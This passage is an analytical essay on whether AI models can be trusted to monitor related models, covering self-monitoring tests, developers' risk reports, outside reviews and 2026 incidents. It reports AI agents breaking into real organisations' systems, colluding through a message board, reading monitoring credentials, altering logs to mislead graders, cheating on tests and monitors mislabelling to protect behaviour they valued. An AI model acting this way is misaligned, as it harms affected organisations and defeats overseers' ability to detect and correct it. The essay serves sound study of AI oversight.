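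Values can also influence a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that, when asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities to users considering an investment in Anthropic than to users considering one in OpenAI. Neither the answers nor the written reasoning mentioned this influence. The judges in the mislabelling experiment often explained their motives, but developers cannot count on other monitors to do so.

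### Anthropic's test of a model monitoring itself

Anthropic's tests in which its models monitored copies of themselves come closer to real monitoring, and the company saw no concerning behaviour in them. For the April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, its automated audit tool created honeypots, situations in which a misaligned monitor would have a reason to overlook another instance's misconduct.

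The result is reassuring but weak. The samples are small, the scenarios were written by a model and may not be realistic, and Anthropic doesn't report the number of runs. Even if there were 50 runs without a failure, and any failure would have been detected, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on how often Mythos Preview would overlook its own misconduct in such situations.

Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. That is better than having Mythos Preview grade itself, but Opus 4.6 is Mythos Preview's immediate predecessor and could share its blind spots and standards. Opus 4.6 was also one of the judges that gave wrong labels in the mislabelling experiment. Nothing suggests that it faced a similar conflict when grading the honeypots, so those grades may be accurate, but people or an unrelated model would need to check a sample to confirm this.

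The mislabelling experiment, published three months later, also shows that results depend heavily on the scenario. Mythos Preview showed no problem in Anthropic's honeypots, but it mislabelled most cases in which an accurate label threatened behaviour it valued. A developer who tests a monitor only with obvious misconduct, such as stealing data, could miss this problem. The test would also need to include agents that break rules for reasons the monitor might share.

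Anthropic's check did not compare how Mythos Preview treated itself with how it treated other models. A clean result suggests that the monitor was not badly lenient in those situations, but a developer choosing between a related and an unrelated monitor needs to know how much they differ in leniency.

### What a better experiment would vary

A better experiment would have each monitor read the work of four agents: a copy of itself, another model from its family, a model from a different family by the same developer, and a model from a different developer. Each agent would commit the same kinds of misconduct, some of it for reasons the monitor might find sympathetic. People would establish the correct verdicts, so that no model related to the monitor did the grading.

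The researchers would first choose monitors that catch equal shares of an unrelated agent's misconduct and raise equal numbers of false alarms. Otherwise a weak monitor could look loyal. They would also need to allow for differences between the agents, because one agent's misconduct may be harder for every monitor to notice. If m stands for a miss rate, the extra leniency towards a relative is

(m related monitor, relative's work − m related monitor, stranger's work) − (m unrelated monitor, same relative's work − m unrelated monitor, same stranger's work)

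Here, "unrelated" means that the monitor is related to neither agent. Suppose the related monitor misses 12% of its relative's misconduct and 6% of the stranger's, while the unrelated monitor misses 9% and 6%, respectively. The related monitor's miss rate is six points higher for its relative than for the stranger. Three of those points come from harder cases and three from leniency. With 1,000 cases per rate, chance alone could produce a difference of about three points, so the researchers would need about 5,000 per rate to be confident of an effect this small.

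To find the cause of a monitor's leniency, the experiments would also vary the agent's name, the wording of the transcript and the consequences of a report, because each possible cause would produce a different pattern of results. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a template for varying the name, since its experiments changed only the family information that agents could see about one another. In a monitoring experiment, the same transcript could carry the agent's true name, a false name or no name.

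| Cause | Where leniency would appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | In transcripts that a relative wrote, whatever name they carry | Having an unrelated model reword the transcripts |
| Shared standards | In certain kinds of misconduct, whichever agent commits them | Defining that misconduct precisely in the instructions |
| Protection of the agent | Where the monitor believes that the agent is a relative and that a report would harm it | Telling the monitor that its report will not affect the agent |

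If the agent's name changed the monitor's verdict regardless of the consequences, that would suggest simple group bias. An effect that appeared only when a report would lead to the agent's retraining or shutdown would be much stronger evidence that the monitor meant to protect its relative.

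## How developers' risk reports carry trust from one model to the next

Developers already use models to check related models, and they have to justify this with the evidence available. Anthropic does so in its risk reports, where it argues that its models are unlikely to cause serious harm. It repeatedly relies on the continuity argument, because a new model has no record of its own and the models that help test it are older, related ones.

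### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as very low but not negligible. It based this rating on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models that the company knew better, and an incomplete set of monitoring and security measures. Anthropic said the risk might rise substantially if any of these grounds became much weaker.

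Opus 4's similarity to earlier models supported several parts of the case. Those models had been unreliable at complex tasks in both testing and use, which made it easier to believe that Opus 4's errors were genuine. Anthropic had also tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 before release, less formally than Opus 4, and Sonnet 3.7 then behaved largely as expected. This suggested that such tests predict how models of this kind behave in use.

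Sonnet 3.7 helped to evaluate and monitor Opus 4, so Anthropic also had to explain why it trusted Sonnet 3.7. Its main reason was that people had spent dozens of hours reviewing the model's outputs, and its secondary reason was the model's behaviour in deployment. That order makes sense because the reviewers examined the work that Sonnet 3.7 would do as an evaluator, whereas the public mostly used it as an assistant.

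Dozens of hours do not cover many cases of misconduct, though. Suppose reviewers spent 50 hours reading random transcripts at two minutes each, and 1% of the transcripts contained misconduct. They would have read 1,500 transcripts, including 15 with misconduct. Even if Sonnet 3.7 had caught all 15, it could still miss nearly a fifth of such cases. Reviewers can learn more in the same time by choosing suspicious transcripts, as long as they don't rely on the model to choose them.

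### Opus 4.1 and the lighter audit

Anthropic wrote the pilot report so that its conclusions could extend to later models. It left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use, since a successor would not have such evidence at release. It also listed conditions that a successor would have to meet, which Claude Opus 4.1 did but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

Opus 4's audit included well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction. Opus 4.1 had a lighter audit, and much of the assurance about it came from the audit of Opus 4. Whether relying on that earlier audit was reasonable depends mainly on how likely the additional training was to introduce a new fault.

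An invented example shows why. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Opus 4 has a hidden fault its audit missed. Suppose also that Opus 4.1 would inherit any such fault, and that a second audit by the same methods would miss it again. Finally, suppose a full audit finds 80% of new faults and a lighter one finds 50%. The table gives the chance that Opus 4.1 has a hidden fault after it passes its audit.

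| Chance that the new training introduced a fault | After a lighter audit | After a full audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 10% |

If the new training was a small change, the lighter audit adds only about 0.6 percentage points of risk, and nearly all the risk comes from Opus 4. Auditing Opus 4.1 more thoroughly by the same methods would then be a poor use of time. A new kind of test would be more valuable because it might reveal the inherited fault. If the change was large, the lighter audit leaves considerably more risk than a full one.

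### Less weight on the argument in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic trusted Claude Opus 4.5 as an evaluator for the same reasons it had given for trusting Sonnet 3.7. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 also extended its trust in Opus 4.5 to the goals of the new model, arguing that the two models were so similar in training and ability that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have acquired coherent dangerous goals.

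METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to unpublished information about how Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the changes in scale and training were plausibly large enough to prevent it from drawing strong assurance about Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.5's behaviour. It classed this as a minor issue and still agreed that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have such goals.

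METR's own tests gave some reason for the doubt. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found Opus 4.5 cheating in five runs and Opus 4.6 in 19. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. METR warns that neither comparison was rigorous, partly because it used different methods to detect cheating in the two models. Cheating on a test is also very different from sabotage. But the results suggest that a behavior can become noticeably more common from one model to the next within a few months.

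Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview makes the continuity argument more explicitly. Models up to Opus 4.6 were too poor at concealment to hide coherent bad goals throughout heavy use, and nobody saw warning signs of such goals after release. So Anthropic's development process tends to produce models without such goals, and Mythos Preview, which came from a broadly similar process, probably lacks them too.

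The incapacity argument thus supports trust in a newer model, even though that model may be too capable for the argument to apply to it. The older models' clean record is informative because those models were weak, and the similar training is the reason for extending the conclusion to a stronger model. This inference is sound only if the added ability does not itself change the model's goals or make existing bad goals worth acting on. Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been over their predecessors, so Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before but still counted it as some evidence.

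Anthropic also said that similar training would not always be enough to justify trusting the next model. If somebody poisoned the data for one model but not its predecessor, the two could behave very differently. The company has measures against this but could not rule it out. In research on deliberately misaligned models, small changes to Anthropic's normal training had not readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. This is evidence against a sudden accidental change, but the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic had limited confidence that the finding would hold for a much more capable model.

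Similar training can also preserve faults. Anthropic believes that blackmail by Claude models in simulations comes from behaviour learned in pretraining that later training did not suppress enough. In Opus 4 such extreme actions were rare, but more common than in earlier models. A developer who trusts a model because it was trained like its predecessor should therefore expect it to share the predecessor's known faults, and possibly some unknown ones.

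Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic withholds key details of how successive models differ. According to a footnote to the April report's passage on continuity, the company removed some content to protect its intellectual property. METR also reworded one point in its review to reveal less about the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR did not think the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report hid much that would improve public understanding of the risk. That judgement is useful, but a developer outside Anthropic cannot estimate the most important number in the Opus 4.1 example.

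### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August 2026 report keeps the continuity argument. It covers two models in detail, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor that Anthropic calls Model 2. One of its main claims is that these models are very unlikely to have unknown severe pervasive misalignment, meaning serious bad aims that influence most of what a model does without anyone having noticed them.

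Anthropic gives four grounds for this claim and rates each separately. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment of the new models. It judges it only "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with deliberately bad training and on the particular training that the new models received. Anthropic therefore rates the argument from continuity with earlier models as highly as the direct tests of the new models, and more highly than the review of their training.

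Several moderate arguments can justify a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. But these four partly depend on a separate claim in the report, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. If the models do have such abilities, the clean behaviour of recent predecessors and the results of the alignment assessment are less informative. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes. It also lists the possibility that relevant abilities and inclinations change suddenly with scale, which is the main danger in arguing from a predecessor.

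The misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low", which Anthropic attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. The continuity argument remained after the change, but it is less reassuring when the predecessors have misbehaved, since a successor that resembles them may do the same.

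The size of the step from Mythos 5 to Model 2 is also hard to judge. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic considers Model 2 a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview was. If so, the continuity argument should regain some of the strength it lost in April. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to a big jump on a test of whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, from 50.3% for Mythos 5 to 62.8% for Model 2. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, so Mythos 5 was a step back on this test. The size of the step depends on the measure, and nobody has shown which measure best predicts a change in goals.

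Public use is also harder to rely on as evidence about Model 2, because the public had no access to it when the report came out. Anthropic's staff use it heavily to write software and produce training data. If it later monitors its own successor, only those staff and perhaps a few outside testers will have had the chance to notice a bad habit.

### Older models as auditors of newer ones

Together, the reports show how trust passes from one model to the next. For each model assessed, the table lists a related model that helped monitor or grade it.

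| Report | Model under assessment | Related model that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Opus 4.5 helped to assess Opus 4.6, and within two months Opus 4.6 was helping to assess its successor, Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.5 had missed a fault in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.6 might have missed the same fault in Mythos Preview.

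Suppose the older model does not treat quietly skipping a failing test as a fault. It gives a high rating to a newer model that does this, and the developer deploys the newer model with the habit. The newer model then applies the same standard when it evaluates its own successor. The older model can also pass on the habit during training. Anthropic uses its training monitors to filter the examples on which it fine-tunes new models, so the next model can learn to copy behaviour that a monitor does not flag.

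A simple calculation shows how such faults might accumulate. Suppose that a hidden fault arises in 5% of new models, and that a sound auditor misses it one time in five. The developer repairs every fault that the auditor finds, so 1% of models enter service with the fault. A faulty model always passes the fault to its successor, and when it audits that successor, it misses the fault nine times in ten. If f is the chance that the current model has the fault, the chance for the next one is

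0.01 × (1 − f) + 0.9 × f

The chance that a model is faulty rises from 1% in the first generation to about 4% in the fifth and levels off at about 9%. If people also check every new model and catch half of the faults that the auditor missed, the long-run chance falls to about 0.9%. The risk falls tenfold, rather than by half, because catching a faulty model also prevents it from auditing the next one. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any check that does not share the auditor's faults.

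Anthropic has several checks of this kind. Its staff read some transcripts without using a model's scores to choose them. Staff, users and outside researchers report surprising behaviour. People also review code before it enters the company's shared software, although models assist with that review. Outside reviewers can ask questions that a model would not. According to the Anthropic pilot report, METR's questions revealed internal misunderstandings about whether training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning.

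People cannot replace models for most of this work. After several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The first scan looked for traces such as public internet addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person would need more than 75 working years to read them. Searching for an address requires little judgement, so the results are unlikely to depend on a monitor's views about which conduct matters. Reviewing the flagged transcripts does require judgement, but people or an unrelated model could repeat the review on a random sample.

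The August report also includes Claude's review of its risk assessment. Such a review may find gaps in the reasoning, but if Claude shared a blind spot with the models in the report, its review would probably not flag the lack of a test for it.

METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying their judgements, to reduce the risk that models collude or that one model misses something important. METR had in mind reviews of training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. A model had scanned these environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic then had people do a basic review, which found no sign that the unscanned environments were worse than the rest. This substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

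### Whether hidden misalignment would have shown

The whole series depends on the claim that somebody would have noticed if an earlier model had been pursuing bad goals. Somebody would notice only if the model acted on those goals, the act left a trace in something that a person or monitor examined, and that person or monitor recognised the misconduct.

Monitoring inside Anthropic was incomplete when Opus 4.6 came out, and METR's review recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code use from 10% to nearly 100%. If a monitor with 91% recall reads a random tenth of all sessions, it has about a 9% chance of catching a single bad act. It would miss all of ten such acts nearly 40% of the time. A model would have to commit about 32 before the chance of catching at least one reached 95%, compared with two at full coverage. Staff and security systems might catch some of the acts that the monitor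 did not read, so these figures understate the total protection. They are consistent with Anthropic's claim in the pilot report that it would probably detect a model that attempted a large number of suspicious actions.

A serious event can also stay hidden in records that nobody has examined. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search for incidents had missed. The set contained a January incident of unauthorised access to a real system, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. During that time, in April, Anthropic cited the lack of warning signs after release in its past models, including Opus 4.6, as support for trusting Mythos Preview. The incident does not show that Opus 4.6 had a hidden goal, because it took place in a test and the model's instructions described a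 simulation without internet access.

Developers have found milder faults sooner. After releasing Opus 4, Anthropic found through a larger investigation that the model sometimes encouraged the delusions of seriously delusional simulated users if a conversation went on long enough. Pre-release tests had been largely encouraging because Opus 4 usually rebutted such delusions early on. Anthropic did not think the problem changed the risk of sabotage, and its discovery is modest evidence that people keep looking for faults after a release. But a model has no reason to hide a habit of agreeing too readily, so the discovery is little evidence that people would find faults a model tried to conceal.

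Anthropic has tested its auditing methods more directly by training models to misbehave and checking whether auditors can find the fault. The methods behind the Opus 4 audit had succeeded in two such exercises before the pilot report. In a later exercise, auditors examined three models that sabotaged work without much effort to hide it. A person working with the automated auditor caught all three, while the automated auditor caught only one by itself.

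The difference suggests that human judgement still adds a lot, although three models are too few to measure how much. A method that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in twenty. Overt saboteurs are also easier to find than models that conceal their intentions, so the automated auditor's two misses matter more than the human-assisted successes.

In the most recent exercise, monitoring flagged what the audit had missed. This supports using both, because an audit can create only some of the situations that a model will meet, while monitoring covers the situations that arise. A candidate monitor that passes a pre-release audit may likewise have a fault that appears only in use, and the developer then needs something else to watch the monitor.

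The claim is hardest to defend for a model that decides it must avoid being caught. Anthropic acknowledges that such a model could keep a clean record for many months after public release. The company considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because weaker models would first have tried the strategy and failed visibly. That reasoning is plausible if ability grew gradually and the earlier failures happened where people were monitoring. It does not by itself apply to a model much more capable than Opus 4.6.

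According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's August report also concedes that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe and may understand more about how the company oversees them. If so, fewer misaligned models would make the visible mistakes the argument depends on.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot. It saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its review of the Opus 4.6 report is the most detailed on trust. METR asked Anthropic to clarify more than two dozen points. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two objections it had classed as significant and six minor ones.

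METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it did not agree with all of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment. METR marked its view of that claim as "Uncertain" because the evidence did not strongly support it. A month later, Anthropic's argument for trusting Mythos Preview relied on a closely related claim, that Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide such goals in heavy use.

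Much of METR's doubt came from signs that Opus 4.6 could tell a test from real use. METR expected models to recognise that many of Anthropic's scenarios were artificial, including those in which a model monitored a copy of itself. It thought such tests were not very informative unless Anthropic also studied how often models recognised them and whether this changed their behaviour. METR also pointed to known misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that it might have missed more.

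Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would struggle to spread its aims to other sessions because monitors and staff watch the channels between them. METR replied in its review that a prompt that triggered misalignment in one model might also affect the monitors, which is another reason to prefer a monitor with a different training history.

METR's other main objection concerned Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, which came mainly from a survey of 16 staff. Five at first said that such a replacement was already possible or likely within three months, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. The objection affects the continuity argument because a developer that cannot measure a model's ability well cannot tell how much more capable it is than its predecessor.

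METR relied partly on the deployment record, writing that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. This is reasonable evidence against frequent, visible misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against misbehaviour that is rarely triggered or a model that waits before misbehaving, and METR did not claim otherwise. Even though METR had access to unredacted documents, the written arguments alone did not give it the same confidence.

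METR also criticized another part of Anthropic's February reporting, concluding in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A reader who sees only that METR and Anthropic gave similar ratings in some areas could therefore overestimate how much the two agree on the arguments.

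Reviewers' access has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

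For a second review, METR had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, they were further from their well-studied predecessors than Anthropic believed, and the continuity argument deserves less weight.

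### Practice at other developers

Other developers have also made arguments about which models can be trusted to monitor, though not always based on a predecessor's record. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o read a more capable model's written reasoning on programming tasks, and GPT-4o was good at spotting when that model cheated. The result supports using an older model as a monitor, but it is evidence only about how often the monitor would miss cheating by mistake. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4o would deliberately stay silent about cheating it had noticed.

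Phuong and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made the incapacity argument more directly. They built tests of whether a model can get around oversight and whether it understands its own circumstances, reasoning that a model that fails them is very unlikely to cause serious harm through a hidden plan. The models they tested did not show worrying levels of either ability. A developer can repeat such tests on each new model, so the argument does not need an honest predecessor. It could therefore support trust in a monitor from a family whose earlier models the developer knows little about. However, the argument depends on the tests drawing out everything the model can do, and it no longer applies once a model passes them.

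Companies describe their own arrangements in different terms, so they are easier to compare when an outside assessment applies the same questions to all of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this kind, in which METR assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside four participating companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A developer considering a rival's model as a monitor could similarly ask for an outside reviewer to examine which models had graded it, how many of those models' judgements people had checked, and how much its training differed from its predecessor's.

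## What the incidents of 2026 show about deployment records

Anthropic and METR both took some reassurance from the lack of known incidents after a model's release. Since then, several AI companies have disclosed serious incidents weeks or months after they happened. A deployment record can therefore look clean for months after something has gone seriously wrong.

### Six cases and their dates

Suppose the developer of the new coding agent had started looking for a monitor on 1 July 2026. None of the six cases below was public by then, although five had already begun.

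*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to retrieve hidden information from fictional companies' computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of these incidents was in April. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. In August it found another incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which it disclosed in September.

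On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. Google had an incident during a test in May and confirmed it in September.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on cybersecurity tests. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code collections. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved, and told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

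In the remaining case, a safeguard failed from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's filters against helping people make biological weapons did not run on conversations with the contractors who rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access without these filters and produced some 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reported. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report of 14 August.

The table separates the time a developer took to discover each case from the time it then took to disclose it.

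| Case | Happened | Developer learned | Those affected told | Public told | Delay in discovery | Delay in disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September | September | About 7 months | Weeks |
| Anthropic, three later incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | About 3 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Google, test incident | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Unclear | Unclear |
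| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Unclear | 6 to 11 weeks | 10 to 40 days to tell the government |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 7 days after it ended | 1 day |
| Anthropic, missing filters | May 2025 to April 2026 | April 2026 | No known victims | 14 August | 11 months | About 4 months |

Late discovery misleads a developer's staff as well as outsiders, while late disclosure misleads only outsiders. Anthropic's staff did not know about the test incidents until July, so before then even an honest answer to a customer's question would have been wrong. From April to August, they knew about the missing filters but outsiders did not. Google's total delay was between three and five months, but the known dates do not show how much of it came before Google found out.

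The long delays in discovery depended heavily on when somebody had a reason to search, and do not mean that the evidence was hard to find. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to look, in transcripts it already held, but it started only because of OpenAI's disclosure.

The cases also weaken the assumption that people harmed by a model will complain. A developer that waits for complaints will mostly hear from victims with good security. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face did notice, which helped OpenAI trace the attack within days.

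Some known incidents never become public in any useful form. In its review of the August report, Claude objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without that incident. A customer who finds no incident in such a report cannot conclude that the developer knows of none.

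### What the monitors flagged and who acted

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

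On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the service unavailable, another alert led responders to take it offline and block the routes the agents had used. The incident response leaders did not yet understand the importance of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI stopped the tests and began to disable them throughout the company only after a further alert on 19 July.

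The security tool had therefore worked two weeks before the attack, so a count of its misses would not show the failure. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Outside evidence on this point is limited because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June fall outside that period.

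The agents also targeted the monitoring system. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. OpenAI found that agents sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders, but it saw no case where this changed the logs that graders or monitors read. A deployment record is only as reliable as its logs, so a developer needs to keep those logs where agents can't alter them.

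Anthropic's usual monitoring was not running on the tests that led to its incidents. The company explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It also found that staff had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. If a monitor's record counts such warnings as false alarms, it will understate how often the monitor was right.

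The contractor case left even less evidence, because the setting that switched off the filters also switched off their logging. Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reasonable evidence that little went wrong, but reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would show how much Sonnet 5 might have missed.

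### Testing the monitors afterwards

Anthropic later ran several monitors on transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its cyberattack filters would have stopped all three, but the company does not use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much of the intended work. Two general-purpose monitors gave mixed results. One was Claude Code's auto-mode monitor. The other, based on Claude Opus 4.8, reviews transcripts after the event and also reads the agent's reasoning.

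| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| Later review | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the agent wrote about the harm |

The two monitors did badly on different incidents. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts this pattern when different cases are hard for each method. Both monitors run on Claude models, so the difference probably came from what they read and were told to look for. Three incidents are too few to estimate a correlation, but they suggest that a developer can gain some useful diversity without using another company's monitor.

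The later review missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning led the monitor, Opus 4.8, to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. Removing it should have made less difference if Opus 4.8 had been protecting a related model, so the monitor appears to have made a mistake. Even 1% of the roughly 1,900 actions in the run would be about 19 flags, and whether those would have reached a person depends on how the company filters and ranks them.

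Such tests cannot replace a record of monitors in use. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that it tested. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. But Anthropic built those monitors after the incidents with that behaviour in mind, so their success is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar case.

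### Cooperation among agents

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case so far of agents working together without permission. It grew out of small exchanges in training. On 12 May, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes began to leave their own. By July they had conventions for sorting messages, sharing tools and settling conflicts. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

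The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the work. They mostly discussed problems they could not solve honestly. The 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training in which it rewarded agents for cooperating through an approved tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

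The main lesson about collusion is that separate copies of a model may find a way to communicate even when nobody has given them one. The agents also tried to mislead automated graders, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. A monitor is also an automated check, so agents that behave this way might try to mislead it too.

However, each agent could benefit from the message board, because other agents might help with its task. A monitor that stayed silent would gain no such help unless it shared the agents' aim. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved a single copy of Claude, and the company found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence.

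The 2026 cases mostly concern agents in tests or training, often with their normal safeguards switched off. None shows a monitor noticing misconduct and deliberately hiding it. The cases are good evidence that people can miss serious misconduct for months, but they do not show how often monitors would conceal it. The nearest evidence comes from questions Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at points along its transcript. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. The sample is small, but it gives some reason to think a model's reports can depend on who it expects to read them.

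### What a usable record states

After Anthropic's July disclosure, the office of US Representative Casar asked which period, models and kinds of test the company's search had covered. It also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A developer choosing a monitor needs answers to similar questions.

The record has to specify the exact model version, because a record for "Claude" or "the Mythos series" can hide large differences between close relatives. Anthropic simulated its incidents and counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, its successor. Anthropic warns against relying on the precise order of the models, but the gap between Mythos 5 and the others is large.

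The record should also list the tasks, including those that other organisations ran, because a record that omits an area of use can show no incidents there simply because nobody checked. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's first risk report, in February, had not considered the contractors' platforms, and the company has since corrected its assessment of the risk at that time.

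The number of runs in a deployment record is useful only alongside the number that gave the model a real chance to do harm. Anthropic's July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic described the 141,006 as runs in which Claude could have obtained open internet access, though thezvi wrongly treats them all as having had it. Anthropic didn't say how many offered a real chance to do harm. When the simulation gave Mythos 5 such a chance, the model did harm in most runs. The simulation probably overstates the normal rate, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but the contrast shows why the number of opportunities matters.

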